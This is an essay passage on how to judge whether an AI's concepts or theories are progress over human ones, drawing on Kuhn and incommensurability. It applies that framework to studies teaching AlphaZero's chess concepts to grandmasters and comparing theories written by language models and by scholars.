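When one theory improves on another, the relation between them is lopsided, as momentum shows. In Newton's mechanics a body of mass m and velocity v has momentum mv. In relativity, where c is the speed of light, it has momentum

mv / √(1 − v²/c²).

At the earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres per second, Newton's formula and relativity's differ by about one part in 200 million. At 90% of the speed of light, Newton's formula gives less than half the right value. Relativity therefore explains why Newton's formula worked for planets and why it fails in particle accelerators, whereas Newton's theory gives no reason why its formula should ever fail. Hooker and Hooker note that most such relations between theories take the form of limits. Here the old formula is the limit of the new one as v/c approaches zero.

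The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes how, in some revolutions, a problem that mattered to the old tradition disappears from the new one, which philosophers call Kuhn loss. Followers of Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to explain why bodies attract each other. Newton's did not, and many people at first rejected it for that reason. Physicists later stopped treating the question as a scientific one, until general relativity answered it. Newton's theory clearly improved prediction, but someone who insisted on a mechanism for gravity would also have counted a loss, so whether a new theory counts as progress depends on which successes people want to keep.

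### Four tests

These definitions suggest four questions to ask about a machine's account and a human one.

*Do they predict equally well on new kinds of data?* More data of the same kind is not enough. The orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly but forces badly. Researchers can ask this question even when one theory can't be translated into the terms of the other. Paul Feyerabend, who popularised incommensurability along with Kuhn, thought that "temperature" had incommensurable meanings in thermodynamics and in the theory that heat is the motion of molecules, but he still held that an experiment could decide between the two theories. Einstein had used the molecular theory to predict how tiny grains suspended in water would jiggle at random, and observations matched his prediction.

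*Can each be translated into the other?* We have to check each direction separately, because one account may contain everything in the other and more. (If a concept is a natural latent, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees translation in one direction.) Matching particular cases isn't enough. Kuhn borrowed an example from the linguist John Lyons, who pointed out that French has several words for floor coverings but none that means the same as "mat". For each occasion when a cat sat on a mat, some French sentence describes it, but no single French sentence covers all those occasions and no others.

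*Does either account explain the other's successes and failures?* If the machine's account explains when ours works and when it fails, and ours can't do the same for the machine's, that is good evidence of progress. If only ours can explain the other, the machine has probably learned a quirk of its data. In the earlier example of ship photographs, the camera's grain explains both the classifier's success and its failure on pictures from other cameras.

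*Can people learn the machine's concepts?* By this Kuhn would mean using them correctly in new cases, with or without a definition.

| Question | Equally valid alternative | Progress by the machine | Incommensurability | A quirk of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction on new kinds of data? | Yes | No, the machine's account does better | Either | No, the machine's account fails |
| Translation? | Often both ways, but not always | Usually from our terms into the machine's, at least roughly | Fails in some areas in both directions | Either |
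| Does one explain the other's record? | Neither has the advantage | The machine's explains ours | Either | Ours explains the machine's |
| Can people learn the concepts? | Usually | Usually, perhaps with difficulty | Yes, as a second language | Often, but they are useless elsewhere |

The incommensurability column has the fewest firm answers because incommensurability concerns how two vocabularies relate, while the other columns concern how good the accounts are. One of two incommensurable accounts can be better than the other, as Copernicus's astronomy was better than Ptolemy's, or the two can be equally good, as the finite and infinite theories of space may be. Showing that a network's concepts resist translation therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should adopt them.

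Whether people can learn a new concept is the least useful test for telling these possibilities apart. People could learn to spot a camera's grain, so learning a concept doesn't show that it is worth having unless the learners also do better at something that matters independently. Failure to learn is ambiguous too, because a Martian's theory of gravity that fills hundreds of pages might be an advance that no human could hold in mind.

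A real advance, an equally good alternative and a quirk can all have the same test score before anyone collects new kinds of data.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the program that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

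AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations while its network evaluates the positions. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it had rejected. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's activity after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ for its activity after t moves of a rejected one. They looked for a list of weights v, with as little weight in total as possible, such that

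v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

A concept in this sense is a pattern of activity that is at least as strong at every step of the preferred plan as at the same step of the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, the pattern must instead be no stronger at any step of the preferred plan. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move.

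The researchers then discarded most of the candidate concepts in two stages. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Next, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity produced by AlphaZero's games than from the activity produced by human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

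*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of this work, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's answers and the continuations behind them, without any label or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

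| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

In one position the grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left the opponent's king exposed, so in one continuation AlphaZero could give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and improved from none to two correct out of four positions for this concept.

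The 2023 version describes another case, in which the grandmaster failed to learn a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more priority to getting the king to safety early.

### What the chess study tested

The results fit progress better than the other readings. Winning is an independent standard in chess, and AlphaZero meets it better than people do. Part of its strength comes from calculating far more than anyone can, but the grandmasters had no extra computing power when they improved. If they did learn the concepts, some of AlphaZero's advantage comes from ideas that people can use.

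The evidence that they learned these particular concepts is weaker. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if 8 concepts improved, 2 got worse and 3 stayed the same, all by whole numbers of positions, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain still probably isn't due to chance, but it is much less certain.

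The grandmaster study also had no control group. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they found that lessons on a concept worked better than lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison with the grandmasters. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odd-looking moves, though they add that elite players already do this routinely. Giving some players unrelated examples of AlphaZero's play would have helped to show whether the grandmasters learned the concepts or just this habit.

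Nobody ran the translation test in full. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activity, so translation from our terms into AlphaZero's at least partly works. In the other direction, Schut and colleagues linked the new concepts statistically to familiar ones such as control of space, and wrote rough descriptions that they admit may not capture the new concepts. They point out that any description in ordinary words will make a new concept sound like old ones. Their novelty filter shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but people may be able to describe moves they seldom play, so the filter doesn't settle whether the new concepts can be translated into our terms.

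The players learned from examples rather than definitions, much as Kuhn's physics students did, so the study is compatible with a local failure of translation. It is equally compatible with a complicated idea that someone could eventually put into words.

The evidence on explanation is anecdotal but suggests progress. AlphaZero's analysis shows why the natural bishop move is less effective and identifies the pawn that makes the sacrifice work. However, some human habits may be better for human purposes. AlphaZero evaluates moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, and it gets no extra reward for winning quickly. A tired player short of time may sensibly choose a safe move, or complicate a drawn position in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. If so, AlphaZero's priorities and the human player's suit different problems, and neither set is better overall.

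The study also doesn't rule out that the players learned some of AlphaZero's quirks. The 2023 version cites work by Lan and colleagues suggesting that small, deliberate changes to a position can mislead AlphaZero. The players scored a point for agreeing with AlphaZero, so copying one of its mistakes would also have raised their scores. Testing whether they won more games, or checking the moves with a different strong program, would have reduced this worry.

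### Theories written by AI systems and by scientists

Language models can write their theories down, which makes them easier to compare than chess concepts, which researchers had to extract from a network's activity. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 73 scholars (13 senior scientists and 60 doctoral students) and 25 language models to predict which academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality.

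The possible predictors included the estimated share of women among a paper's authors and whether a social science journal had published it. Contributors chose the single variables and the combinations of two variables that they expected to matter most, and predicted the direction of each effect. They also drew a causal diagram and wrote an explanation. Li and colleagues scored the predictions against patterns that machine-learning methods had found in a large sample of papers. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what guessing would give, and −1 is complete disagreement. Li and colleagues also combined the predictions within each group.

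| Task | Average human | Average AI | Humans combined | AIs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single variables | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single variables | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of variables | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender, pairs of variables | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The average AI system predicted better than people on two of the four tasks (single variables for gender and pairs of variables for race). The other two tasks showed no significant difference. Combining predictions helped people more than AI systems because people's errors were more varied, and the combined human prediction was significantly better on single variables for race.

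The AI theories were more elaborate than the human ones. The diagrams the models made before seeing the results had about seven causal paths and five latent variables, while the human diagrams had about five paths and two latent variables. Raters who didn't know the source preferred the AI theories, but within each group, more complicated theories didn't predict better. The extra latent variables look like what Quine called stuffing, since they added claims about unobserved things without any visible gain in prediction.

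These results are weak evidence of progress by the AI systems. The systems anticipated some patterns better than the scholars did, but Li and colleagues did not show that the content of the systems' theories was the reason. They note that the task, predicting patterns in a large body of text from a fixed list of variables, may have favoured language models. The scholars also received no payment for accuracy, although those who completed the survey in one sitting spent an average of 2.7 hours on it.

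The study could hardly have found incommensurability, because a panel of human experts chose the variables, and the models had learned from human writing and wrote their theories in ordinary language. People and AI systems also made similar mistakes. For instance, both tended to overlook gender-related variables when predicting papers about race, which suggests that they divided up the subject in much the same way.

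The near-tie on single variables for race also does not show that the theories were equally valid alternatives, because the patterns were correlations, which quite different causal theories can imply. Li and colleagues suggest that social science may often have several good theories of one subject, whereas physics more often has a single best one. They did not test whether this was true of any of the theories in their study.

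Both the AI systems and the scholars revised their theories after seeing the results. The AI systems made larger changes, but the size of those changes was unrelated to how wrong their predictions had been, while the scholars changed their theories more when their predictions had been worse. This comparison measures how each group responded to its own errors, but nobody asked whether an AI theory could explain why a human one had failed, or the reverse. Nobody taught the AI theories to people or tried any of the theories on a different kind of data. Researchers could do both at once by giving the AI theories to one group of scholars and the human theories to another, then asking each group to predict the patterns in newspaper articles or parliamentary speeches.
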